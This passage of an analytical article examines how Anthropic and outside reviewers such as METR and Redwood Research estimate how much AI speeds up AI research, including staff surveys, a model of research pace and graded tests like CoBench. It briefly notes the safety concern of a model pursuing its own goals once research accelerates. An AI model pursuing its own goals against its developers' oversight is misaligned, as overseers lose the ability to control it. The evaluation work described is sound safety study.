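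The last would be by far the most impressive, but the analyst guesses it is only about 1.55 times. The first can be much higher because it counts quick tasks that people would never have done by hand. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been answering the first question and therefore overestimating their gain.

The difference matters for the threshold. Redwood Research offers a simple model:

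pace of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (pace of research) + ⅓

All quantities are multiples of their level without AI help. The final third is progress from training models with more computing power, which faster staff don't affect. The analyst is unsure of the exponent for staff speed and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the model to three possible values of the true gain, with computing power unchanged.

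| True increase in the speed of staff | Pace of AI progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 times | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 6 times | 1.47 | 2.12 | 2.67 |

If staff really worked 4 times as fast, AI progress could be anywhere from a third faster to just over Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. But with the middle exponent, staff working 40 times as fast would speed up progress more than fivefold, so the two models give very different results. They could be reconciled if Anthropic regards its survey answers as greatly inflated, but in that case it should say so.

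The same system card contains some evidence that staff reports are inflated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. This looks much like a novelty effect, although Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims.

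### Fifty percent more productive, 67% more merged code

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its staff worked. The study included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers reached through internal channels and direct contact. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Their self-reported productivity gain rose from 20% to 50%. The company also reported that engineers were merging 67% more code changes per person per day.

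Both results suggest that engineers became more productive. The second doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it is good evidence that they were finishing more code changes, which would be surprising if Claude had made them slower. But it can't confirm the 50% figure, because merged changes, like pull requests, vary in size, and neither result has a comparison group. New colleagues or different projects could also have affected the count.

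Some of the additional changes were probably small. According to the survey, 27% of the work would not have been done without Claude. In the usage data, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed what Anthropic calls "papercuts", minor annoyances that people would normally put off. These fixes may be worth making, but they don't bring the next model much closer. If 8.6% of the merged changes were such fixes, and nobody used to make them, leaving them out would reduce the 67% increase to 53%.

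The self-reported gain includes AI's effect on reading, planning and discussion, which the count leaves out and only the researchers can describe. But people may report a 50% gain partly because they see themselves merging more code. If so, the two figures agree because one is partly derived from the other.

### The case for asking staff

Companies still have sensible reasons to run these surveys. Anthropic argues that building tests that represent its researchers' work could cost more than measuring AI's effects inside the company, and give worse results. A survey takes days instead of months and can take place before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model much. The respondents also know which parts of research are difficult. Although Redwood Research was unhappy with the poll for Mythos Preview, it thinks careful surveys of this kind are among the best ways to assess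 an unreleased model.

The surveys' most useful results may be the comments, because other people can check them, whereas nobody can check a productivity gain of 700% without knowing what it means. Staff said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. They also said that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were weak at managing week-long, ambiguous tasks and at understanding the organisation's priorities. Other people can check claims like these by giving the next model a week-long task.

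METR recommends that companies ask how much more valuable people's work has become, not how much faster it goes. It also recommends that they use large enough samples and preferably survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR also asks for neutral wording, a description of how long people had used the model, and an answer option for chances below 1%.

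Asking about value would probably help most, since it accounts for the extra tasks that people would never have done by hand. Larger samples would reduce the effect of chance, but the poll of 130 people shows that they don't make up for a vague question. Managers can compare several employees and have less reason to defend their own working habits. But most managers in the Australian trial couldn't confidently identify Copilot's work, so managers at an AI company would need records of what their teams had finished. Redwood Research cares less about a representative sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what the question means, ideally through an outside organisation that asks the same questions at every company.

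### Errors in each direction

Overestimating the time saved in an office pilot wastes some licence fees, but in a safety decision it could lead a company to delay a model or spend months on safeguards it didn't yet need. After too many false alarms, the company may also start explaining them away. An overestimate can mislead people outside the company too. The Redwood Research analyst had expected AI to be able to automate coding in about four years, but would shorten that to 1.3 years if staff at Anthropic really were working 4 times as fast.

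If a company underestimates how much AI is speeding up its research, it could develop and use a model without safeguards that its own policy requires. Anthropic is concerned that research could accelerate until its current methods of assessing and reducing risk stop working, and by then the change may be hard to reverse. Underestimating is probably worse than overestimating, although overestimating can cause needless delay, which also does harm.

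If heavy users of Opus 4.5 said they were twice as productive and were overestimating, as METR's programmers did, their true gain was even further below the limit of 3 times, which is reassuring. But an employer can't assume that staff always overestimate. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated their gain, and respondents who have had a model for only a few hours may not have found its best uses. Staff may also leave out research that AI agents do by themselves when they estimate their own productivity.

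The table above shows that even a small error in the estimated gain could change the conclusion. With the middle exponent, progress is less than twice as fast as before if the true gain is 4 times, but more than twice as fast if it is 6 times. To rule out that progress has reached a threshold, a company needs to show that even the highest plausible gain would leave it below that threshold, which a median survey answer doesn't show.

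A company can also avoid relying on the survey's result. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it was dealing with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided to publish a report explaining this anyway, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A mistake in the survey therefore mattered less.

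### From questionnaires to graded work

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped listing a staff survey among its evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the most weight to the company's experience of using the model in its daily research, where the model did not seem close to replacing staff. This is still a judgement by employees, but it comes without a stated question, a number of respondents or a range of answers, so it is not necessarily better evidence than a weak survey.

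One candidate is a test called CoBench, which uses problems Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the solution, and has to find the cause of the problem. An AI model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

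The test doesn't require anyone to guess how long work would have taken, and the company can repeat it for each model. An AI grader could be biased towards answers written by AI, but this grader can compare each answer with the known cause. However, finding the cause of a known fault is only a small part of research. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, although staff felt it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the score may reflect a flaw in the test, partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to carry out shorter investigations. The staff's impression could instead be wrong, and without a survey, outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

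Anthropic also tracks the overall pace of its research, but it has redacted many of those measures. It reported that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of that pace, but said there were early signs of possible acceleration and that it was less confident than before. METR's outside assessment, published two months later, found that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, though that alone doesn't show how much of the speedup was due to AI.
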